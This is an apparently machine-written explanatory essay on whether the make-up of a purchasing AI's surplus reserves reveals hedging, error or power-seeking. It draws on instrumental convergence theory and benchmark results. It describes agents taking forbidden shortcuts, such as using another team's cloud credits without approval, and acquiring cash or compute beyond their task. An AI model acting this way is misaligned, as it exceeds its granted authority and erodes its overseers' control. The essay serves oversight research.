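# Fungible stockpiles as evidence of instrumental resource acquisition by supply-chain AI

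## What is the fungibility criterion, and what is it meant to decide?

The fungibility criterion is a proposed rule of thumb for people who oversee AI systems that buy, stock and schedule on a company's behalf. Under it, the make-up of a system's reserves is a clue to why the system built them. Surplus parts that fit a single product look like caution about that product, whereas surplus cash, computing power or influence over suppliers looks like a set of resources that would serve many purposes, including ones nobody assigned. Strictly speaking, a thing is fungible if its units can replace each other, as one banknote replaces another. Here fungibility means, more loosely, how much of an asset's value survives a change of use.

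A hypothetical maker of packaging machines has handed its purchasing to an AI system. The plan was to end the quarter with 80 custom gearboxes in stock, but the system holds 120. It also holds $2 million more cash than budgeted. It has bought an option (a right without an obligation) to use a contract manufacturer's production line for four weeks, and that line can build any of the company's three models.

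The gearboxes fit only one model and would fetch little more than scrap value if customers stopped ordering it, so it is hard to see what the system could do with them except build that machine. The cash could buy gearboxes next month, but it could equally buy cloud servers or an exclusive contract with a steel supplier. The production line falls in between because it can switch among three machines but cannot be spent like cash. A finance controller who sees these reserves in a quarterly report must decide whether to leave them alone, trim them, or investigate the system that built them. Cutting a justified reserve may halt assembly the next time a shipment is late, but keeping an unjustified one leaves the system with more resources than anyone decided to give it.

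### What purchasing systems decide, and why their reasons are hard to see

*The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes older automation that followed fixed rules, such as reordering when stock falls below a target. Newer systems choose order quantities themselves. Researchers tested algorithmic buyers against human ones at Alibaba's retail platform Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*. A technology roadmap from MIT describes AI agents that track stock levels, predict demand, place orders, negotiate with several suppliers and reroute shipments after a disruption. In effect, such an agent also sets the safety stock, the extra units a firm keeps because demand and delivery times vary.

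The same roadmap includes working capital (the money a firm has tied up in stock and unpaid invoices, less what it owes its suppliers) only in its vision for 2040. The packaging-machine case therefore gives its system wider authority than the roadmap projects for the near future. The criterion requires wider authority than ordering parts because it depends on what a system chooses to hold, and a system that can only order parts has no such choice.

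It is hard to learn why a system holds what it holds by asking it or looking inside it. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a vision statement based on work by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, warns that inventory policies learned by trial and error can be too complex to interpret. Some newer systems learn the forecast and the order together. Their demand forecasts may not match real demand, because training tuned them to yield good orders, so a planner who reads such a forecast will not find the reason for the order in it.

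*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, scores what the agents do to their environment, partly because the reasoning they write out may not reflect their real reasoning. A stockpile's composition is appealing as a sign for a similar reason, because we can read a stock ledger and a bank balance whatever the system writes about them.

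Overseers also have to worry about misspecified objectives, which are goals or scores that differ from what the operators want. Ordinary accounting can produce one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine, scores each run by net worth: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. That is a sensible way to rank models in a simulation, but if the machine maker adopted the same formula as its purchasing system's standing target, forty surplus gearboxes would count at full cost even if no customer ever ordered that model again. The system would lose nothing on its score by buying them.

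### The criterion, in a weak form and a strong form

A buffer is anything kept beyond expected need so that a surprise does not stop the work, such as spare parts, money or machine time. Hedging means paying a known cost now to limit an uncertain loss later. It is a reason for holding a buffer, so calling the forty gearboxes a hedge already makes a claim about why the system holds them. Here, prudent hedging means holding a reserve because the protection it is expected to give the assigned task is worth its cost.

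*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines an instrumental goal as one that an agent does not value directly but pursues in order to achieve something else. For example, most people buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere. Theorists call an instrumental goal convergent when it is useful for a very wide range of further goals (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). Acquiring resources is the standard example. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* quotes the AI theorist Steve Omohundro: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." He meant space, time, matter and energy, but the point also applies to money and computing power. Convergent acquisition is then the gathering of resources because they would help with a wide range of goals, beyond what the assigned task justifies. It does not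 require a separate drive to own things.

With those terms the criterion comes to two conditional claims:

- If an AI system holds more task-specific parts than a stated model of its task requires, the excess points to prudent hedging. (A task-specific part is an item that loses most of its value outside the product or process it was bought for.)
- If an AI system holds more general-purpose assets than that model requires, the excess points to convergent acquisition. (A general-purpose asset keeps most of its value when moved to another task.)

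Both claims depend on the overseer's model of what the task requires. The plan called for 80 gearboxes. If the plan were complete, the other 40 would protect against nothing, and it would be odd to call them prudent. They can be a hedge only if the system is covering a risk that the plan omitted or underrated, such as a gearbox supplier in financial trouble. The excess cash may also cover such a risk. An excess holding is primarily a mismatch between the overseer's model and the system's behaviour, and sometimes the model is wrong.

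The weak form of the criterion is that a stockpile's composition is some evidence of motive. An excess of general-purpose assets is more probable if the system is acquiring for wider ends than if it is hedging, and the reverse is true for an excess of task-specific parts. The weak form requires only that the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, be above one, so even a ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence, would satisfy it. The strong form is that composition identifies the motive, so the overseer needs no other evidence. A controller who accepted the weak form would read the option contract and ask for the forecast behind the cash, while one who accepted the strong form would freeze the account and approve the gearboxes without further checks.

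The fungibility criterion combines a claim from inventory economics with a claim from AI theory, but neither field established the criterion itself. The first claim is that a custom gearbox pays off only if the company keeps building the machine. The second is that general-purpose assets serve nearly every goal, and the inference from this claim is less secure than it looks. Arbital illustrates it with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller cannot tell what the structure is for, but concludes that some intelligence built it, because many different goals would call for moving matter and energy efficiently. The traveller can therefore infer that something was pursuing a goal, but not which goal. A stockpile of cash is similarly poor evidence of which goal an AI is pursuing, because cash serves nearly every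 goal, including keeping a machine maker supplied.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish "goal robust" power, which keeps one fixed goal within reach when circumstances change, from "goal agnostic" power, which would help with many possible goals. In their example, two people are travelling to an airport, and one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. The money could buy many other things, but its owner carries it only to reach the airport. Assets that would be useful for many goals can therefore be held for just one, although the claim about general-purpose assets treats them as a sign that the holder has wider goals.

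An agent also may not pursue everything that would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that writers often move from the claim that certain things would raise the chance of reaching many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue those things, without showing that the first implies the second. Arbital itself allows that an agent might acquire only the minimum its task needs if a bounded effort can satisfy its goals and its objective also penalises large side effects. A purchasing goal such as "keep this factory supplied through March" sounds bounded, but "minimise the probability of a stoppage" does not, because one more dollar in reserve can nearly always lower that probability a little.

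Ordinary inventory practice also complicates the claim that fungible stockpiles are evidence of instrumental resource acquisition. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* lists backup capacity and diversified suppliers as traditional ways to manage risk. A cautious human planner might buy something close to an option on a flexible production line.

### A surplus has at least three possible explanations

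The criterion names prudent hedging and convergent acquisition. It leaves out error, and with it the misspecified objective, which can produce the same stockpile with no hedging and no wider aim behind it. Each explanation can account for every item in the packaging-machine case:

| Surplus | Prudent hedging | Convergent acquisition | Error or misspecified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 extra gearboxes | The supplier is unreliable, and one missing gearbox holds up a whole machine | Buying most of the supplier's output gives the system a say over its terms | The system misread a delivery date and ordered twice |
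| $2 million extra cash | Cash covers shortages that no one can name in advance | Cash would pay for computing or contracts outside purchasing | The system's score rewards a high balance at quarter-end |
| Option on a flexible line | Demand may shift among the three models | Control of scarce capacity brings bargaining power | The system overestimated how much demand varies |

The hedging explanation for cash is plausible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical AI that manages a warehouse and has a digital wallet for buying new stock. According to the paper, an agent doing this job well will conserve its resources, and may spend them on better inventory tools or on more of the items that ran low before. In this example, conserving a general-purpose asset is part of doing the assigned task well.

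Purchasing agents also make large errors, which deserve as much attention. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain. Players pay for excess stock and for orders they cannot fill. Many of the earlier models had costs about ten times those of human teams, and their total costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of the mean. Some agents responded to a stockout with an excessively large order, which Long and colleagues compare to panic buying. A fixed budget reduced this over-ordering. The stock such an agent accumulates is task-specific, so anyone applying the criterion would mistake the error for prudence.

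Comparing hedging with acquisition leaves out a third explanation, which is error. Even if task-specific surpluses are more probable under hedging than under acquisition, as the weak form requires, they may be more probable still under error. In that case, a controller who finds forty extra gearboxes should mainly suspect a mistake, which the two-way comparison would not reveal. The three explanations also call for different responses, since a hedge needs no action, an acquisitive system needs narrower authority, and a faulty forecast or badly chosen score needs repair.

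The boundary between a misspecified objective and convergent acquisition is not always clear. A system whose score includes the closing cash balance gathers cash because the score counts it, and would do so even if cash had no other use. A system with a different wrong objective may gather cash as a means of achieving it, and the bank statement would look the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the general point that nearly any goal involves subgoals, and that a system may act against its operators' wishes because the path it chose still earns the most expected reward.

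### Has anyone tested it?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested the criterion directly in supply-chain AI. A direct test would need agents that are free to build either kind of reserve, and a way to set or learn an agent's objective without inferring it from the reserve. The closest existing work lacks at least one of these.

In the Beer Game each player decides only how much to order, so no agent can favour one kind of asset over another. Vending-Bench lets agents choose between stock and money. Its net-worth score adds the two together, but Backlund and Petersson also track the cash balance separately. In the run with the highest net worth, the model kept adding to its storage at the expense of cash. Backlund and Petersson read this as a degree of mismanagement, because the records show the model ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage.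 They are judging one run from its records, but they class a task-specific surplus as an error. More recent simulations also focus on totals. *AutoVend* (2026), in which one agent runs 20 vending sites from a shared warehouse, observes that tests of AI sellers mainly measure the accumulated economic outcome.

Outside supply chains, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, come closer to the idea of an excess holding. They had AI models administer a Linux computer, defined the minimum resources and permissions each task needed, and checked whether the models acquired more. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. Although this setting is much tidier than a factory, the AI judges that graded the runs tended to flag too much, and Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that judges and models face the same ambiguity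 about what a task requires. Anyone overseeing a purchasing system faces that ambiguity too, and must also account for uncertain demand.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, some with a forbidden way to get more resources. In one, an agent could avoid a slowdown in cloud services by taking another team's credits without approval. In another, it could submit a computing job under an account with a higher quota. Across all seven tasks, including ones about shutdown and memory, the agents took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%). The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the experimenters blocked the permitted route, so that only the shortcut would finish the task. This increase also covers all seven tasks, but it suggests that agents often take such shortcuts because the assigned task needs them. The benchmark has no matching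 set of task-specific resources to compare with the credits and the quota, and it labels an agent's action without attributing a cause.

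## What makes a resource general-purpose, and can that be measured?

The fungibility criterion depends on an asset's breadth of use. Applying it requires ranking assets, because few of the things a factory holds are as general as cash or as specific as a custom gearbox. Fungibility in the strict sense, meaning that units are interchangeable, does not give a useful ranking. A thousand identical custom screws are perfectly fungible with one another, but if their thread fits only one machine, nobody else wants them. Used delivery vans differ in mileage, so a buyer has to inspect each one, but almost any business could use one.

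In 1988, the economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward called a resource "plastic" if its user may choose among "a wide range of discretionary, legitimate decisions", a term Peter Klein discusses in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007). The word "legitimate" is important when the user is an AI system. A company can spend its cash on nearly anything, but a purchasing system with authority to pay only approved suppliers for listed parts cannot. How general an asset is therefore depends on who controls it and under what permissions. An accountant would rate the cash by what the company could do with it, but an overseer worried about the system's reach should rate it by what the system could do with it, including by getting around its spending controls.

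### Use, exchange and influence

An asset can be general because its holder can use it directly in other tasks, exchange it for other goods, or influence other people and firms with it. Common holdings differ a good deal in which of these they allow:

| Asset | Use in other tasks | Exchange for other goods | Influence over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | None until someone accepts it | Nearly complete | High, through prepayment or exclusive deals |
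| Compute | Very broad | Depends on whether the contract allows resale | Low, unless others are short of it |
| Flexible capacity | Any product the line can make | Depends on whether the contract allows transfer | Moderate, since rivals cannot book the same weeks |
| Standard components | Several products | Possible, usually at a discount | Low in normal times |
| Custom parts | Almost none | Scrap value | Usually none, except over someone who needs them |

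Capacity can fall almost anywhere on this scale. In 1919 the American firm Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to build car bodies for General Motors. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, points out that if General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched immediately and without cost to making bodies for other car companies. The packaging-machine maker's option is more general than Fisher's plant because it covers a line that can build three models. But all three models belong to the same company, and if the contract forbids the company to transfer its four weeks, capacity that is general within the company has no value outside it.

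Influence does not require a general asset. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a newspaper publisher who relies on a printing press that someone else owns. If the publisher cannot quickly find another press, the owner can threaten to stop printing and demand a higher price, even in breach of contract. The press gives its owner power over one customer and perhaps over nobody else. (Scarce parts can work in the same way.)

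### From asset specificity to a score

Economists usually study generality through its opposite, asset specificity. Oliver Williamson, who made the concept central to the study of how firms organise their dealings, defined it by whether other users can put an asset to other uses without it losing productive value. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, measures the degree of specificity as the value lost when an asset moves to its next-best use, and gives the example of a phone charger plug that fits only one maker's phones.

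Klein, Crawford and Alchian measure this loss in money. They define an asset's quasi-rent as its value in its present use minus its value in its next-best use. In their example, a publisher pays $5,500 a day for the services of a press that costs $1,500 a day to run, so the press is worth $4,000 a day where it is. It would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so its quasi-rent is $3,000 a day.

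A quasi-rent in dollars cannot tell us whether a large asset is more specific than a small one, so it helps to use a ratio:

f = value in next-best use ÷ value in present use

An asset with f = 1 loses no value when it changes use, and one with f = 0 loses all of it. The quasi-rent divided by the present value is 1 − f. For the press, f is 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25.

The score in this example also depends on which alternatives count. Another publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press without moving it, which leaves $2,000 after running costs and gives f = 0.5. That is double the score when the next-best use is a sale elsewhere. Before scoring an asset, an overseer therefore has to decide whether the system would have to sell it or could put it to another use where it stands. If both are possible, the next-best value is the higher of the two.

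The ratio reflects use and exchange but not influence. Klein and colleagues note that if an asset can move to another user at no loss while something keeps similar assets off the market, its owner earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent. Such an asset scores f = 1, as does an ordinary one that anybody can buy, but only the scarce one gives its holder much bargaining power. Supplier leverage therefore needs a separate assessment, and a low f does not prove that an asset gives its holder no power over others.

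### Substitutes for a number nobody records

Company accounts do not include f, and the nearest large body of evidence comes from bankruptcy. American companies that reorganise under Chapter 11 must estimate what their assets would fetch if they closed and sold everything over six months to a year. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) collects these estimates from about 400 cases. In the average industry, inventory would sell for 45% of its book value, and property, plant and equipment for 35%. Inventory would sell for 88% of book value at car dealers, 36% at machinery makers and only 15% at restaurants, where most of it is fresh food. An asset can therefore have a low f because it spoils before anyone else can use it, even if it would suit many other businesses.

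These recovery rates differ a little from f because Kermani and Ma divide by cost less depreciation, not by value in present use. A company uses many assets together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Kermani and Ma add that a ratio based on present use could be lower, since assets are often worth more in use than they would cost to replace. In that case, recovery rates will tend to overstate f. The rates are also industry averages, so the 36% for machinery makers covers both custom castings and ordinary bolts. An overseer would do better to ask a parts broker for a quote on each major item and use the industry figure as a check.

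If quotes are unavailable, customisation is probably the best single indicator. Kermani and Ma tried to explain why recovery rates on fixed assets differ between industries, using transport cost, speed of depreciation, and design's share of production cost (their proxy for customisation). Setting the design share to zero would raise the predicted recovery rate by 58 percentage points, compared with 12 for transport cost and 11 for depreciation. Their measures explain only about 40% of the variation, and they concern buildings and equipment, so for parts I would treat this finding only as a guide.

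Companies can also count how many of their products use a part. In their work on component standardisation, Wackner and Treleven describe the most traditional such measure, the degree of commonality index, which is the average number of uses per component. Calculating it requires only a list of the parts in each product. But a bolt that a company uses in only one product would get the lowest possible count, even if every hardware shop would take it back.

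The number of alternative suppliers is another rough sign of whether a resource is general-purpose, since a part that many firms make is usually standard. *Supply Network Fragility, Inventory Investment, and Corporate Liquidity* (Sanz, 2024) found that over 20% of the inputs used by a sample of American manufacturers had a single global supplier, while bearings, gears and bolts had many. But the number of suppliers measures how easily a company can buy a resource, not what the company can do with it afterwards. Cobalt, for example, comes largely from one country but goes into many different products.

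Kim and Kung (2013) used a broader count in *Asset Redeployability, Economic Uncertainty, and Corporate Investment*. For each of 180 types of asset, they calculated the share of 123 American industries that buy it, ignoring industries that account for less than 0.1% of the spending on it. Truck trailers score 0.65 and the drilling of oil and gas wells scores 0.02. Kim and Kung gave plainly customised assets, such as custom computer programs, a score of zero. They then averaged the scores within each industry, weighted by spending, to get an index that ranges from 0.12 to 0.68 with a mean of 0.41.

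This index may not track resale value. Kim and Kung (2017), in *The Asset Redeployability Channel*, report that more redeployable assets have higher recovery rates and trade more actively. Kermani and Ma, however, found that the index did not seem to explain recovery rates for fixed assets in their data. They suggest this is because few industries use ships and aircraft, which last a long time and can travel to a buyer under their own power, while nearly every industry uses computers, which lose their value quickly. The result also depends on how finely statisticians divide assets into types. The computer example matters most for an overseer, because surplus servers may be among a company's most general-purpose assets this year and worth very little in a few years. The overseer would need resale prices to detect that loss of value, since a count of industries measures only how widely the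 servers can be used.

### Scoring the excess

Suppose a pump maker's purchasing system controls $1 million of assets. All figures below are invented, and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Asset | Held | f | Held × f | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom housings | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Standard controllers | 300 | 0.6 | 180 | 250 | 50 |
| Cash | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
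| Flexible capacity | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 470 | 800 | 200 |

The weighted score for the whole stockpile is 470 ÷ 1,000, or 0.47. The score for the excess alone is (50 × 0.6 + 150 × 1.0) ÷ 200, or 0.90.

The second figure is the relevant one for the criterion, because the task already explains the $800,000 of needed assets. Their composition reflects the product. A company that builds pumps in custom housings will hold many custom housings whatever goals its purchasing system has. If the system had held exactly what the task required, the stockpile would have scored 0.36, and an overseer who tracked only the overall score might well dismiss the difference between 0.36 and 0.47 as minor. Scoring only the excess removes the housings from the average and shows that most of the surplus is cash.

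A surplus housing that no pump will ever need is worth almost nothing in its present use, so a strict calculation would divide by a number near zero and make even scrap look general-purpose. The practical solution is to value each surplus unit as if the task needed it, usually at replacement cost. The overseer should also report the dollar amount with the score, because an excess of $2,000 could score 0.90 as easily as one of $200,000. Here, about $180,000 of the excess value would remain after a change of use.

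In this case, the result depends little on the f values, which are mostly guesses. If f for the controllers were 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the excess would score 0.85 or 0.95. The f value for flexible capacity has no effect, because none of that capacity is in excess.

The score also depends on the model of need. Suppose a second analyst looks at the same stockpile and concludes that the pump maker needs only $250,000 of housings, because orders are falling, and all $200,000 of the cash, because a supplier has started to ask for payment in advance. The total excess is still $200,000, but it now consists of $150,000 of housings and $50,000 of controllers, and it scores 0.23. The surplus looks like acquisition under the first analyst's model but like hedging or overstocking under the second's.

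Need is hardest to estimate for the assets that raise the score. A planner can work out the need for a custom housing from the forecast for one pump. *Safety stocks and component commonality* (1985) explains that when several products share a component, the usual link between its safety stock and the service level breaks down, which makes the right stock difficult to determine. The need for cash is even harder to estimate because cash pays for every product, wage and repair, so a pump maker cannot calculate its minimum cash balance from a parts list.

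Subtracting need line by line can also create a false surplus. If the system held $300,000 of housings and $300,000 of cash, the table would show a $100,000 shortfall in housings and a $250,000 excess in cash. But $100,000 of that cash may be there to buy the missing housings. The cash can fill that gap only if the supplier delivers fast enough, so the overseer has to compare rows before calling the cash excess.

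### Where the score breaks down

A shortage changes both halves of the ratio. Suppose a standard controller cost $100 and brokers now offer $300 for it. Measured against its purchase price, its f is 3, which would make it more general than cash. But if the pump maker would lose $1,000 in delayed sales without it, its value in present use is $1,000 and its f is 0.3, which would make it less general than cash. Both calculations are reasonable. Ordinary business cycles are less of a problem. Kermani and Ma found that when an industry's sales growth was 10 percentage points higher, recovery rates on fixed assets rose by only about 1.5 points. But that is an average over whole industries, and a sudden shortage of one chip could change the price of one part much more. A shortage also makes cash less useful, since it can't buy a part that nobody is selling.

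The score also adds up assets one at a time, although many are useful only together. Custom housings score 0.1 and controllers 0.6, but a few weeks on the assembly line can turn them and some motors into pumps, which a distributor might buy at close to full price. Servers without electricity or a network connection are worth only what a reseller will pay. For the median company in Kermani and Ma's bankruptcy sample, the assets sold separately would bring about half of what the business was worth as a going concern. Kermani and Ma estimate that the share is about a third for the median public company. An AI system that assembled complementary resources could gain much more freedom of action than the sum of their scores suggests.

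Finally, some of the most general holdings are rights, which may not be on any inventory list. American companies did not have to put operating leases on their balance sheets until 2019. The omission was small in most industries, but at the median restaurant or department-store company, leased assets come to more than 20% of owned ones. Rights can also be worth more than their recorded value. Appraisers expected the purchased intangible assets of bankrupt airlines, which include rights to routes and airport gates, to bring 136% of book value. But at Lyondell Chemical, appraisers expected to recover nothing from $305 million of prepaid expenses and other current assets. A purchasing system's prepayment to a supplier could likewise have no resale value, and so an f of zero, yet still give the system priority access to that supplier's output. The packaging-machine maker's option on four weeks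 of production might appear in the accounts only as a small fee. An overseer has to read the contracts to find such rights, including any cloud quotas, delivery priorities and exclusivity clauses that the system has negotiated.

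## Why would an AI with wider aims collect general-purpose assets?

Under the criterion, surplus cash and computing power count as signs of convergent acquisition. The reasoning comes from an argument about machines in general, which doesn't mention supply chains. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The usual illustration is a chess-playing robot. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore forms subgoals of getting more of both, which could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer.

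An AI with wider aims may collect money even if nobody designed it to want money. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that the word "drive" can mislead here. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but we would not normally say that they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom used the argument to guess at an intelligent agent's intermediate goals when we know almost nothing about its final one. But he qualified the part about resources, because their value depends on what an agent can do with them, and that depends on technology. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. An agent that cannot convert generic resources into something useful, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. A purchasing system lacks such technology,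 but it can use markets to convert cash into gearboxes, cloud servers or freight without any engineering. Money therefore fits the argument better than a warehouse of raw steel would.

An AI with a modest goal may still acquire many resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources repeatedly checking the count and whether each paperclip meets its specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action is better, it has no reason to stop. A system whose job is to keep 80 gearboxes in stock could likewise keep repeating stock counts and adding backup contracts. The example assumes that checking has no downside, though, and a company can create one by charging its purchasing system for whatever it uses.

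### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express these arguments mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent follows the feasible plan with the highest total utility, summed over the final states of all the regions. The important case is a region the agent is indifferent to, because anything it does there can only be a means to something elsewhere.

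Suppose the agent can do something in that region that yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources allow a better plan than any available without them, then every optimal plan exploits the region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

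The proof assumes that resources only add to an agent's freedom of action and so are "never detrimental". In a company they can be, because idle cash has a financing cost and stock takes up space and goes out of date. The theorem also gives general resources no advantage over specific ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count anything that makes further actions available as a resource, and they give the agent one utility function rather than averaging over many possible goals. In this model, an agent whose best plan needs custom gearboxes will collect custom gearboxes, even if they have no other use.

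Generality enters with Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They defined the power of a state as the best value an agent could achieve from there, averaged over a range of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies:

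power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best value from s − reward at s]

For example, suppose the reward in each state is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end can get only that state's reward, so the power of the state is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it can choose the better of two rewards, and the power is 2/3. With a third state to choose from, the power would be 3/4.

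Turner and colleagues proved that if the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, the state with more options has at least as much power under "most" reward functions. Moving towards it also tends to be optimal, as long as the agent has no other route into either set of states. "Most" is defined here by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each side.

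The result depends on that shuffling, because it counts every arrangement of the same rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that their theorems hold even if we know which reward function the agent will optimise, but the count then includes shuffled versions of the function that the agent isn't pursuing. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they also conjecture, rather than prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1, meaning that the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

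Real systems are rarely optimal, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. Learned policies should therefore tend to seek power under most settings of the reward function, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney set out to assume less about the agent's goals and surroundings in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He used decision trees in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is chosen by a random process that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between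 all the outcomes.

From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, or probability distributions over the final outcomes. Tarsney treats one position as more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because whichever lottery it would have picked before, it can now move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small risk of a bad result to reach such a position. These results assume that the observer doesn't know what the agent wants, and the even-handed random process represents that ignorance.

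### From power to money, energy and compute

Tarsney connects power to resources through one premise. If more money, energy or compute makes an agent better at pursuing any end it might have, then acquiring them extends its set of lotteries in every direction, and his strongest result applies. He cautions that the connection is somewhat tenuous because the premise involves "quite a bit of idealization". For example, the premise fails in a parts shortage when extra cash cannot buy the missing gearbox.

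The theorem also compares having more with having less, whereas the criterion compares having one kind of thing with having another. If the packaging-machine maker's system spends $50,000 on gearboxes, it gives up whatever else the money could have bought, but keeping the money means it can't be sure of having those gearboxes next week. Neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney accepts that most choices involve trade-offs like this and that real options will rarely, if ever, meet the conditions his strongest results require. Cash comes closest to including the gearboxes when a supplier always has them available immediately at a steady price, but in that case a cautious planner would hold cash too.

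Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of options can predict the choices of a random agent unless we know more about how its goals arise. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

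| Agent's utilities | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. A purchasing system can face a similar choice between paying for a guarantee against the worst stoppage and reserving extra capacity in case demand for its best-selling machine rises sharply. An overseer who knows nothing about the system's objective cannot tell which option gives it more power.

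Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would tempt almost any agent in his model. It may be relatively uninformative in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. A purchasing system with a spending limit and an auditor is clearly in the second situation.

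### A part for one product against an asset for any

Averaging over goals can mislead an overseer. Suppose a factory will build one of four products. A custom part is worth 10 if the factory builds product A and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose asset is worth 6 whichever product it builds, because conversion and delay use up the other 4. If the four products are equally likely, the part is worth 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 on average. If the probability of A is p, the part is worth 10p on average, so it is worth more than the general-purpose asset only when p exceeds 0.6.

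It matters whether this probability is the system's or the overseer's. Suppose the system knows which product it is working towards, but its overseer doesn't and gives each of the four products, A to D, a probability of 1/4. If only the A part and the general asset are on sale, a system working towards A will buy the part, and one working towards B, C or D will buy the general asset. The overseer can therefore put the odds that the system will buy the general asset at three to one.

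Now suppose the supplier also sells a matching part for each of the other products. The overseer still doesn't know which of the four possible goals the system has, and each part is still worth only 2.5 when averaged over them. But whatever its goal, the system will now buy the matching part, which is worth 10 to it, over the general asset, which is worth 6. So no system would buy the general asset, even though it has the highest average value.

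Turner et al. and Tarsney consider many possible goals so that their conclusions don't depend on knowing the agent's actual goal, but the agent acts on that actual goal. Tarsney's definitions also concern choices between two options, while a parts catalogue offers thousands. An asset that would suit many possible agents may therefore be the wrong purchase for each of them.

If the system itself does not know which product customers will order, p is instead the system's own probability. It will then prefer the general asset unless it is more than 60% sure of a single product.

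A long horizon can have the same effect. Suppose the AI can acquire either a reusable tool worth 10 in each quarter the factory builds A or a general machine worth 6 in every quarter. The factory will certainly build A this quarter, but in each later quarter it is equally likely to build any of the four products. The tool has the higher expected value over one quarter (10 versus 6) and over two (12.5 versus 12), but the machine has the higher expected value over three (18 versus 15).

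General-purpose assets are also more useful to an AI whose aims go beyond its task. For example, it could spend surplus cash on computing time for an unapproved project, whereas surplus gearboxes would be little help. Even such an AI has little reason to hold cash if it knows exactly what it wants and can buy it now, so a cash reserve suggests that it is waiting for something or is unsure what it will need.

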